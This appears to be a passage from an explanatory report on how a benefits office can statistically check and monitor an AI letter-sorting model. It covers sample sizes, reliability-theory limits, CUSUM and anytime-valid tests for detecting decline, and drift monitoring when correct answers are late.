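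An office that oversamples a group has to correct for this when calculating the overall error rate. Suppose the group accounts for 5% of the mail. Clerks check 500 letters from it and find 40 errors (8%), then check 500 other letters and find 8 (1.6%). Pooling the two samples gives 4.8%, which is far too high because half the checked letters came from the group. Weighting each rate by the share of mail it covers gives 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1.6%, or 1.92%.

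Oversampling a group also requires knowing which letters belong to it, and the office doesn't know in advance which letters are urgent. Anglin notes that the sample size for recall (the share of urgent letters the model catches) is the number of truly urgent letters in the sample. For a recall of 88%, the Wilson interval runs from 83.8% to 91.2% with 300 urgent letters and from 71.9% to 95.5% with 30. In the development data for DWP's Universal Credit tool, about 1% of messages were urgent. At that rate, DWP would have to check about 25,000 random messages to find the 246 urgent ones needed to measure a recall of about 80% to within five points.

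Published comparisons of language models have the same problem when they divide their results into categories. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of language models' advice, reports that one model failed in 8 of 35 cases of one kind, or 22.9%, with an interval from 12.1% to 39.0%. It warns readers to use such figures only as a rough ranking.

**Related cases** provide less information than independent ones. If an advice charity uses one template for many clients and the model misreads the template, it will get all of those letters wrong. A standard correction divides the number of letters by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of letters from each source and r is the correlation between their errors. With five letters per source and a correlation of 0.3, 753 letters provide only as much information as about 342 independent ones. The office would need about 1,657 letters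 to match 753 independent ones. Anglin finds that this correction is not enough for texts grouped by author. The interval must also use the right degrees of freedom, which makes it wider when the texts come from few people.

Errors can also come in runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore uses two unknown probabilities, the probability that a program fails and the probability that it fails again immediately after a failure. The binomial calculation assumes that the two are equal.

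**Variation between runs** does not change the figure of 753 if clerks check the verdicts the model gave in live use, because a random sample of those verdicts already includes it. But running the same letters again does not replace checking new ones. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026) avoided counting repeated runs as new messages. It combined five runs of each model on 800 test messages, then estimated the uncertainty by drawing 2,000 random samples from the results. Each sample had 800 items, the size of the test set, rather than 4,000, the number of outputs.

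Random variation in the model's output does raise the number of letters needed when the office compares two versions of a model on the same letters. If neither version is much better, the sample size is roughly 3.84 × the share of letters on which the versions disagree ÷ d², where d is the margin of error. For versions that disagree on 1% of letters, a margin of one percentage point takes about 385 letters. If another 4% of letters are borderline and each version sorts them as if by tossing a coin, the versions will disagree on about half of those too. That raises the total disagreement to 3% and the number of letters needed to about 1,150.

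### Label counts in ease.ml/ci

Stricter guarantees can require far more checked cases than these. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a model against conditions set by its users. A basic version of the method needs more than 46,000 labels (correct answers, usually supplied by people) to estimate accuracy within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. At $5 each, those labels would cost the office over $230,000.

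The high reliability explains only part of the gap between 753 and 46,000 labels. At an error rate of 2%, the normal approximation would need roughly 2,700 labels for the same reliability. The rest of the gap comes from using a bound that holds for any true accuracy, which an office doesn't need if it already knows its error rate is low.

An organization needs still more labels if it reuses them to test successive versions of a model. Testing 32 versions takes about 63,000 labels if the developers never see the results, but about 157,000 if they learn after each test whether the version passed. The developers can use that feedback to adapt the next version to the test set, so the calculation has to cover all 2^32 possible sequences of passes and failures. If a vendor tunes its sorter against the same few hundred letters every month, a good score on those letters becomes weaker evidence of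 how well it sorts the rest of the mail.

Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by asking people to label only the cases on which the old and new versions disagree. If the versions disagree on at most 10% of cases, each new version takes 2,188 labels for the same margin and reliability. They tested the system on eight models from a competition to recognize emotions in text. The basic method would have needed 44,268 labels for a two-point margin, while the improved one could use the 5,509 available. The savings depend on the versions being similar and on the inputs not changing. The researchers consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical for many users, but they assume that an engineer needs two seconds per label, and a clerk would need longer than that to judge a three-page letter.

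### The limits found in reliability theory

Engineers who wrote software for aircraft and other dangerous machinery faced the problem of rare failures long before current AI systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1,141,550 years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

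A system that receives few inputs can be easier to test, because engineers can feed it those inputs faster than they would arrive in use. The letter sorter has this advantage and could probably sort 30,000 old letters within hours. But as Butler and Finelli note, someone must also determine whether each answer is correct, and for the office that is most of the cost. (A model judge, which is a language model that grades outputs, would be cheaper but makes errors of its own.)

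Repairing each fault as it appears does not remove the limit. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find and repair the faults that cause frequent failures early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less.

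They also calculate how much a flawless period reveals about the future. If a system fails at a known rate λ, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is e^(−λt). An observer who has seen no failures for a time t₀ does not know λ and has to average over its possible values. If all values seemed equally plausible beforehand, each now gets a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), its chance of producing the flawless period. The average works out to

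chance of no failure for a further time t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So after 30,000 letters without a grave error, there is about an even chance that the next 30,000 will also have none. This is consistent with the rule of three. The office can be confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but at a rate just under that limit it should still expect about three grave errors in 30,000 letters. The chance of no grave error stays at or above 95% for only about the next 1,580 letters, one-nineteenth of 30,000.

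Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, apply the formula behind the rule of three to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. The other comparisons in the report take much longer:

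| Claim about the death rate | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Lower than human drivers' by 20%, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 500 years |

The fleet size is easy to criticize. On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND asked what could justify allowing the cars on the roads in large numbers, which is a different question from whether cars already in mass use have proved safe.

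Forty offices using the sorter could each check 749 letters and together reach the 29,956 needed for the grave error, if they all used the same version and received similar mail. Each office would do about as much checking as it would to estimate its own error rate. But the people writing to those offices would bear the risk while the offices gathered this evidence.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

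### Using evidence from before the test

The RAND calculation uses only the miles driven. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that this leaves out useful information, because a manufacturer should have reasons to believe a car is safe before it goes on the road. A Bayesian calculation can include those reasons, but it normally requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

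Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of work such as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, requires only a partial belief. An assessor might be 90% confident that the failure rate meets some engineering goal. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim under test. After a flawless test, this prior places 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the limit in the claim, where a bad system is hardest to detect. The number of flawless cases needed is then approximately

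n = ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ (p − g)

Here c is the desired confidence, p the limit in the claim, g the goal, and θ the confidence before the test that the goal is met. For cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. If confidence that the cars meet that goal is 90% before the test, showing that they are no worse than human drivers requires 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. If it is 10%, the test requires 476 million miles.

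For the office's grave error, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million, the formula gives:

| Confidence in the goal before checking | Flawless letters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,900 |
| 50% | about 29,700 |
| 90% | about 7,550 |
| 95% | 0 |

As the last row shows, an office can avoid checking by claiming to be confident already, a weakness the method shares with the value-of-information rule. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the goal, and it loses its advantage once failures occur. In one of the paper's examples, with 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one about 79 billion.

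Strong prior confidence is hard to justify for a model that learned its behavior from data. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last n products all met their goal. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet its goal is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. That would be enough for the 90% row for the sorter, but each of the ten earlier products would have had to sort about 3 million letters without an error to show that it met a goal of 1 in a million. The products would also have to be similar, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar software products are. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that evidence from earlier versions probably can't support a reliability claim about a machine-learning component, because nobody can explain well enough how the component works.

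Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety mechanism that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, is a better source of confidence. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The office could similarly add a rule that sends any letter containing certain words to a clerk, whatever the model's output.

An organization can also expand its use of a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on "confidence bootstrapping", which combines staged deployment with conservative predictions over a limited future period. The early stages expose few people to risk, and their results help justify the next stage. The office could start by using the sorter for one district's letters while clerks still read all of them.

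### Checking where the harm would be

Random checks mostly cover letters that could never lead to a grave error. Suppose only letters mentioning self-harm, eviction or a total loss of income could lead to one, and they make up 2% of the mail. A rate of 1 grave error per 10,000 letters overall is then 1 per 200 of these letters, and 598 checks that find no grave error rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. These checks cost $2,990 instead of about $150,000, but collecting the letters still takes three months because only 200 arrive each month.

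This method depends on finding those letters without the model's help. A search for the word "eviction" will miss a letter that says the landlord is changing the locks on Friday, so the office should also check the remaining letters at a lower rate. If clerks check one in 50 of them, each grave error they find counts as about 50 in the estimate. That estimate is very uncertain, but even one error shows that the search is missing dangerous letters.

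Kalra and Paddock list accelerated testing and scenario testing among the methods that could supplement road miles. A hard scenario can reveal a fault quickly, but engineers need to know how often that scenario occurs in ordinary use to calculate a failure rate from it.

### Limiting the harm one failure can do

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) replied to RAND that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, since seat belts and air bags prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. Crashes are also far more common. He estimated from RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would be needed, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. RAND's own figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million miles. Bishop's argument assumes that a self-driving car's crashes would be no deadlier than a human driver's, and counting crashes does not test that assumption.

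The office could also have a clerk skim the "not urgent" pile every evening. If the clerk catches at least nine in ten of the model's grave errors, the model only has to keep them below 1 in 1,000 letters. Showing that takes 2,995 random checks with no grave errors, instead of the 29,956 needed without the clerk. The office can test the clerk by planting such errors in the pile. If the clerk catches 29 in a row, that shows with 95% confidence that the clerk misses fewer than one in ten. Either test could pass by luck, so the confidence in the combined claim is at least 90%, not 95%.

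The planted letters must be ones the model got wrong. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that one program would work when another failed. This improved reliability much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Similarly, the model and a tired clerk could both miss an eviction mentioned only in a letter's last paragraph. If the office planted only obvious emergencies, it would overestimate how many of the model's errors the clerk catches.

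## How often must an organization check to notice a decline in time?

The sample sizes so far apply to an error rate that stays the same while clerks check letters. The office can measure a steady rate by pooling every letter it has checked, but to detect a change it has to give more weight to recent letters. Suppose clerks have found 20 errors in 1,000 letters, and the rate then rises from 2% to 6%. After another 100 letters they will have found about 26 errors in 1,100, or 2.4%, which looks like almost no change.

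Any method of detecting a decline can fail in two ways. It can raise the alarm late, or it can raise a false alarm when performance has not declined. The detection delay is the time, or the number of checked cases, between the decline and the alarm. With a given number of checks, there is usually a tradeoff between a shorter delay and fewer false alarms.

### Repeating an ordinary test

Suppose clerks check 125 random letters a week, 25 each working day. At an error rate of 2%, they should find two or three errors a week. The office could raise an alarm in any week with six or more. If the rate is still 2%, that happens by chance in only 4% of weeks, but the probability of at least one false alarm over 52 weeks is 1 − 0.96^52, or about 88%.

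*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) describes a simple remedy, which is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of a false alarm near 5% for the whole year, the office would have to wait for a week with at least nine errors. If the error rate rose to 6%, about 77% of weeks would have at least six errors, but only 34% would have at least nine. The average delay would therefore increase from 1.3 weeks to about three. Heinrichs expects this remedy to be more conservative than a method designed for a sequence of observations.

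Repeatedly testing a growing set of letters has a similar problem. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) note in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* that repeating a fixed-size test as labels arrive, and stopping at the first rejection, raises the false positive rate. An office that keeps testing after every letter indefinitely will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing has changed.

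Factories have dealt with this problem for decades with control charts, which plot a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend such charts for hospitals' AI systems. They distinguish the ordinary variation that any system shows from "special-cause" variation, an unexpected change that someone should investigate.

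The weekly count of errors is already a basic control chart, but it ignores everything before the current week, so ten weeks in a row with five errors each would not raise an alarm.

### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, accumulates evidence from letter to letter. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%, the office compares how likely each result is at the two rates. An error is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to a running sum. A correct result is slightly less likely at 6%, so it adds ln(0.94 ÷ 0.98), or about −0.042. The sum never falls below zero, and the office raises an alarm when it reaches 4.

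In this example, the chart starts at zero and the clerks find five errors:

| Correct letters before the error | Sum just before the error | Sum just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| 8 | 1.24 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 3.23 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.08 (alarm) |

The first 40 correct letters have no effect, because the sum is already at zero and cannot go lower. Without that floor, a long good period would push the sum far below zero, and the errors in a later decline would first have to bring it back up to zero. An isolated error also has no lasting effect, since 27 correct letters bring the sum back to zero.

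At a true rate of 6%, the sum rises by an average of 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042, or 0.0267 per letter, when it is not held at zero. At 2% it falls by an average of 0.0189. An approximation due to the statistician Abraham Wald turns these averages into waiting times:

checks until detection ≈ (4 + e^(−4) − 1) ÷ 0.0267 ≈ 113

checks between false alarms ≈ (e^4 − 4 − 1) ÷ 0.0189 ≈ 2,600

The approximation assumes that the sum stops exactly at 4, but the last error usually carries it past that, so the chart behaves as if its threshold were somewhat higher. A numerical solution that includes this overshoot gives about 129 checks until detection and about 4,000 between false alarms. The weekly test with a limit of six errors needs about 163 checks to detect the same rise and raises a false alarm about every 3,100 checks, so the CUSUM detects the rise sooner and raises fewer false alarms.

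The office can choose how to balance delay against false alarms. Raising the threshold by 1 adds about 37 checks to the delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. With a threshold of about 7.4, the chance of a false alarm in a year of 6,500 checks is about 5%, and the average delay is about two weeks. The stricter weekly test takes three weeks with the same protection against false alarms.

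Among methods with the same limit on false alarms, the CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay in detecting a change as its threshold grows. Lorden proved this in 1971, and *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cites his theorem and uses a CUSUM to decide when a language model can stop reasoning. The classical theory assumes that observations are independent and that the user knows the distributions before and after the change. A chart designed for a normal error rate of 2% will raise more false alarms if the rate is really 3%.

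*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, shows the same trade-off in simulated declines. The researchers tested a CUSUM chart at several thresholds, with 48 runs across 16 diseases at each one. Doubling the lowest threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the chart then detected 38 of the 48 declines instead of 41, and its average lag for detected declines rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring windows. The chart missed some declines at every threshold because each run had a limited length.

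A chart that averages 4,000 checks between false alarms can still raise one much sooner. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) simulated a CUSUM with limits set to keep the false-alarm rate constant. The time to a false alarm roughly followed a geometric distribution, in which the standard deviation is about as large as the mean. If the office's chart behaves similarly, the chance of a false alarm within its first 500 checks is a little over 10%. An early alarm is therefore a reason to check more letters before withdrawing the model.

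### How many letters the model sorts before the alarm

If the clerks check letters less often, they need the same number of checks to detect a decline, but the model sorts more letters in the meantime. The office receives about 500 letters on each of 20 working days a month. With 25 checks a day, the clerks check one letter in 20, so 129 checks take about five days and the model sorts about 2,600 letters before the alarm. With 100 checks a month, they check one letter in 100, and the model sorts about 12,900 letters.

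The price of a faster alarm is more checking. Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 6% once a year, and the office repairs the model as soon as the alarm sounds. At $5 a check and $50 an error, the yearly costs are:

| Checks a month | Working days to the alarm | Extra errors by then | Cost of checking | Cost of extra errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 516 | $6,000 | $25,800 | $31,800 |
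| 200 | 13 | 258 | $12,000 | $12,900 | $24,900 |
| 500 | 5 | 103 | $30,000 | $5,200 | $35,200 |

The best number is close to 200 checks a month, or ten a day. It grows with the square root of both the cost of an error and how often the error rate rises. If each error costs $200, including the harm to letter writers, the office should make about 400 checks a month. If the error rate rises only once in four years, about 100 are enough. The office can only guess how often the rate will rise, but a guess that is wrong by a factor of four changes the recommended number by a factor of two.

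The table leaves out the work of investigating false alarms, which occur about every eight months with 500 checks a month and every 40 months with 100. If each false alarm takes someone a week to investigate, the office should raise the threshold when it checks more letters.

The figures in the table also apply only if clerks spread the checks evenly. If they check all 100 letters on the last day of the month, a problem that begins on the first day will affect 10,000 letters before anyone can notice it. Checking five letters a day takes the same amount of work and removes this extra delay. Larger batches may still make sense if each session takes time to set up.

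### Tests valid at any stopping time

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, because its running total can't fall below zero and so never gets far from the alarm threshold. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the organization looks at the data and whenever it stops.

Zhou and colleagues explain such tests in terms of betting. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a claim, such as "the error rate is at most 2%," on each checked case. The test rejects the claim when the wealth reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, this threshold is 20. If the claim is true, no bet is favorable on average, and Ville's inequality shows that the chance of the wealth ever reaching the threshold is at most α.

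The office can use the ratios from its CUSUM. Each error multiplies the wealth by 3, and each correct letter multiplies it by 0.94 ÷ 0.98. At an error rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94 ÷ 0.98), which is 1. If the rate is 6% from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 130 checks.

However, the test's wealth has no lower limit, so a long good period makes the test slower to detect a later decline. After 1,000 letters at an error rate of 2%, the wealth has typically fallen to about six billionths. If the rate then rises to 6%, the office needs about 820 more checks before the wealth reaches 20, compared with 129 for the CUSUM. Restarting the test regularly solves this, but the 5% guarantee then applies separately to each restart. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts to monitor credit-risk models.

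An anytime-valid test is therefore most useful for a question with a clear starting point, such as whether a new version of the model is acceptable. A CUSUM is better for watching a model for years and reacting quickly to a change at an unknown time.

### Changes large enough to matter

More data can also produce alarms that are statistically correct but useless. In Heinrichs's example, a model starts with 95% accuracy, and a test with enough data can detect a drop to 94.9% or even 94.99%, although replacing the model would cost far more than the additional errors. For the letter sorter, a rise from 2% to 2.1% would be statistically significant after about 79,000 checks and would cost the office about $500 a month.

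Clerks will rarely check that many letters, but automatic measures cover all 10,000 every month. If the model normally marks 10% of letters as urgent, 10.6% in a single month is already a statistically significant difference, though the cause could be a cold January rather than a decline in the model's performance.

Heinrichs proposes testing only for deviations larger than a tolerance the organization sets in advance. The method estimates a smooth curve of the model's quality over time and raises an alarm when the curve has moved from its baseline by more than the tolerance plus a margin for random variation. The margin allows for possible correlation between neighboring measurements. The method also raises an alarm when quality improves too much, because an improvement without a plausible reason should be investigated. In the office, a sudden fall in errors could mean that clerks have begun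 to approve letters without reading them.

The office's CUSUM can sound an alarm even at an error rate the office could tolerate. If the rate rises to only 4%, the model is still cheaper than staff, but the alarm sounds after about 330 checks on average. This early warning is useful if a repair is cheap. If the office doesn't need it, it can set the chart to compare 4% with 8% instead of 2% with 6%, and the alarm will then rarely sound unless the rate goes above 4%.

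### Separate tests for changed data and worsened performance

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin and colleagues (2025) recommend first testing whether the data have changed since before launch. If they have, staff run a separate test of whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. If it has, they look for the affected groups, collect correct answers for those groups, and recalibrate the model.

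For the office, a new claim form could change the inputs without affecting the model's accuracy. An alarm about the data would then be a reason to check some letters, and withdrawing the model immediately would be a mistake. Using the data test as a gate is risky if it looks only at inputs, because it would miss a rule change that alters only the correct answers. Dolin and colleagues include a separate test for this kind of drift, but it requires correct answers from after the change. (What an organization can do without correct answers is a separate problem.)

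They also distinguish between comparing a model's performance with its own earlier results and comparing it with a fixed minimum. Suppose the office tolerates an increase of two percentage points in the error rate and sets the maximum at 6%. A rise from 2% to 5% exceeds the tolerated increase but stays below the maximum. The office should investigate the cause, but it has no financial reason to stop using the model.

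Average performance can also stay the same while results get worse for one group. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a test for changes in how correct and incorrect predictions are distributed across inputs. For example, errors might shift from typed to handwritten letters while the overall error rate stays at 2%. Such tests need more data as the number of input features grows. The proposal covers predictive models and leaves generative ones, including large language models, for future work. A language model that only sorts letters into two groups is close to the predictive case.

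### How the choice of measure affects detection

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulation to compare several monitoring designs. A hypothetical model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors use the prediction to decide who gets a follow-up appointment. If the appointments work, some patients correctly rated high-risk will not return, and their predictions will look wrong. The letter office would have the same problem if it judged an "urgent" verdict by whether harm followed, since a fast reply may prevent the harm.

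The researchers tested six designs that correct for this effect. The designs used three criteria:

- The model's positive and negative predictions are correct often enough on average.
- They are correct often enough within each of several predefined groups.
- The predicted risks are not too extreme for any group.

For each criterion, the researchers simulated data from ordinary care and data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up, with probabilities that still favored the model's recommendation. They also included a naive design that ignored the model's influence on treatment. They introduced a change after 500 time points and set each design's limits to keep the chance of a false alarm at 10% over 4,000 time points.

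The naive design was the fastest when the change affected all patients and among the slowest in some other cases. Of the designs that corrected for treatment, those using the third criterion consistently detected the change best. Their advantage tended to be larger when the decline was small or affected fewer patients. Randomizing treatment shortened the delay in some cases and lengthened it in others.

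These results come from one invented hospital model, so they do not establish that the third criterion is best in general. The third criterion is also harder to interpret, because an alarm may concern a very small group or mean that the model's probabilities were already wrong at launch. An organization should therefore simulate the declines it fears most before choosing a chart. The office could take old letters with known answers, add errors to the handwritten ones, and count how many checks each design needs to detect the decline.

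*Which Loans, Not How Many* describes a narrower monitor that takes the number of defaults in each month as given and checks only which loans defaulted. A recession that raises every borrower's risk by the same proportion would therefore not cause an alarm by itself, but the monitor could detect that the model's risk scores no longer separate good loans from bad ones as they should. A bank that also wants to know whether total losses are rising needs another measure.

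Adding measures increases the number of false alarms. If the office ran ten independent CUSUMs, each with a false alarm about every 4,000 checks, one of the ten would raise a false alarm about every 400 checks. This can be a serious problem when an organization has little data for setting its thresholds. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested 12 independent measures on synthetic data, using thresholds chosen to produce no false alarms on two calibration series. On new data without any change, individual measures raised false alarms in 4% to 58% of cases, and at least one of the 12 did so in 98.5%.

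A standard correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm among all the measures. With ten measures and a total of 5%, each gets 0.5%. The correction works even if the measures are related, but each chart takes longer to detect a decline. The office should therefore set alarms only on the few measures it would act on, and use the others to investigate causes.

### Fixed schedules and checks triggered by events

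Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether checks should follow a fixed schedule or be triggered by events. A fixed schedule can catch unexpected changes, including updates the vendor did not announce, but it takes as much effort in an uneventful week as in the week after an update. Event-triggered checks focus effort when a change is more likely, but a change that nobody knows about won't trigger one.

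Some changes are easy to anticipate. In a 2022 review, Feng and colleagues advise staff who monitor hospital AI to follow the hospital's current events and subscribe to its mailing lists to hear about policy changes in advance. The benefits office will know when it introduces a new form or starts accepting letters from another district. If clerks check 125 letters on the first day after such a change, they will have almost as much evidence as they would get from two and a half weeks of ten checks a day. If the change brings in a new group of letter writers, the clerks should check letters from that group.

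An organization can also re-evaluate a model when its data changes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals record the characteristics of their images when they accept a model. If the images later differ from that baseline in a relevant way, for example after a change of equipment, the hospital could do the kind of re-evaluation it otherwise does periodically.

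The office can check a model update especially efficiently if the vendor lets it run the old and new versions on the same letters. Clerks then need to read only the letters on which the versions disagree, as in Renggli and colleagues' system. Zhou and colleagues aim to decide whether an update has made accuracy better, worse or different by no more than a tolerance. If the share of disagreements is no larger than the tolerance, the office can tell that the change is negligible without any human labels. For example, if the versions disagree on 150 of 10,000 letters, the error rate across the 10,000 cannot have changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. An office with a tolerance of two points can accept the update without checking a letter, unless it cares about a particular kind of error.

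When labels are necessary, one method collects them one at a time and stops once the evidence is conclusive. A model judge estimates the result for each case and helps choose which cases people should label. In simulations and on two sets of questions, this method needed fewer labels in total than the alternatives. One alternative mostly labels cases where the judge is uncertain, and it needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Because it rarely labels cases where the judge is confident, a single surprise among them would have a huge effect on the estimate. The test has to make small bets to allow for that possibility, even if it never happens.

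Incidents are harder to use as a trigger. If the model puts an eviction letter in the wrong pile and the office hears about it, clerks should check similar letters immediately. But they should not enter the eviction letter in the CUSUM, because they did not draw it at random. Adding 1.10 for every reported error, without counting the correct letters, which nobody reports, would raise alarms even if the error rate stayed at 2%.

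An organization that checks only when something looks suspicious also cannot find out whether its suspicions are reliable. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes this problem for companies that launch product changes based on offline tests. If a company measures the effect on users only for the changes it considers doubtful, it cannot tell from its data whether the offline tests have stopped predicting that effect for the changes it considers safe. Schultzberg's remedy is to also measure the effects of some supposedly safe changes, selected at random. For the same reason, the office needs random checks in weeks when nothing looks suspicious.

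The University of California, San Francisco plans to replace periodic manual monitoring of a small set of measures with continuous, automated monitoring of a broad set, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UCSF to Develop AI Monitoring Platform for Clinical Care*. Fixed criteria will determine when a person must step in. Continuous monitoring can detect outages and changes in the data within minutes, but it cannot track the error rate that quickly if it must wait for clinicians to provide the correct answers. Monitoring a broad set of measures will also require strict limits to keep false alarms manageable.

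For the letter sorter, the office could reasonably check ten random letters every working day, enter the results in one CUSUM, and check a separate batch of 100 or more after an update, a new form or a serious incident. It should decide the batch size and the rule for acting on the results beforehand, or use an anytime-valid test so that clerks can stop early. Otherwise each new event adds another chance of a false alarm.

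## What can be learned when correct answers are missing or late?

Ten checks a day are useful only if a clerk can tell from reading a letter whether it was urgent. In many applications, nobody can quickly tell what the correct answer was. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues point out in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020) that online advertising gets its correct answers automatically and almost at once, while elsewhere they are often expensive, unreliable and late. Labeling even a small sample of medical images takes an expert's time, and experts sometimes disagree about the same image.

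Similarly, the benefits office may not learn that a letter about a dispute with a landlord was urgent until the landlord acts, weeks later. It never learns whether some letters were urgent, because a person who gets no reply may not write again, or because a fast reply prevented the harm.

Late answers add to the detection delay. With 25 checks a day, the model sorted about 2,600 letters before the office's CUSUM chart detected a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%. If each answer takes another 20 working days to arrive, the model sorts 10,000 more. Some errors also come to light sooner than others. If evictions come to light within a week and late payments within two months, last month's error rate will look better than the rate for the month before. The office can avoid this by comparing months using only what it knew 30 days after each one ended.

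When correct answers are missing or late, an organization can use substitutes: changes in the inputs, the model's confidence, disagreement between models, user feedback, and verdicts from a model judge. All rely on assumptions that can fail.

### Changes in the inputs

When correct answers are scarce, organizations commonly use statistics on inputs and predictions as a proxy for performance. The office could record the length of each letter, whether it is handwritten and which form it uses, then compare recent letters with those from before launch and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Testing each feature separately is simple, but as Klaise and colleagues note, it misses changes in how the features are related.

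Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish three kinds of change:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. An example is using a model on younger patients after training it on elderly ones.
- In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, as when a disease becomes more common during an outbreak.
- In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, for example because of new clinical guidelines.

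A test on inputs can detect covariate shift. It can usually detect label shift too, because a change in how common each label is tends to change the inputs. During an outbreak, for example, more patients come in with symptoms. The test cannot detect concept shift if the inputs stay the same.

Suppose that in April the office introduces a new claim form, and 4,000 of the month's letters arrive on it. The model handles them as well as it handled the letters they replaced. In May, a new rule shortens the deadline for appeals, so 500 letters a month that used to be "not urgent" are now urgent. The model still sorts all 500 as "not urgent", which was correct only under the old rule.

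| Month | Change | Inputs compared with the month before | Errors in 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | None | Same | 200 |
| April | New claim form | Very different | 200 |
| May | New deadline for appeals | Same | 700 |

Input drift alone doesn't show how many letters the model gets wrong. An input test would raise an alarm in April, when nothing is wrong, and miss the problem in May, when the error rate reaches 7%, above the break-even rate of 6%. Statistics on the model's outputs would also miss the May problem, because the model still marks the same share of letters as urgent.

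### The model's own confidence

Many models calculate the probability that each answer is correct, called the model's confidence. If these probabilities are accurate, the office can use them to estimate the error rate without knowing the correct answers. Say the sorter has 99.5% confidence in its answers for 8,000 of the month's letters and 92% confidence for the other 2,000. The office would expect 40 errors in the first group and 160 in the second, or 2% of all the letters.

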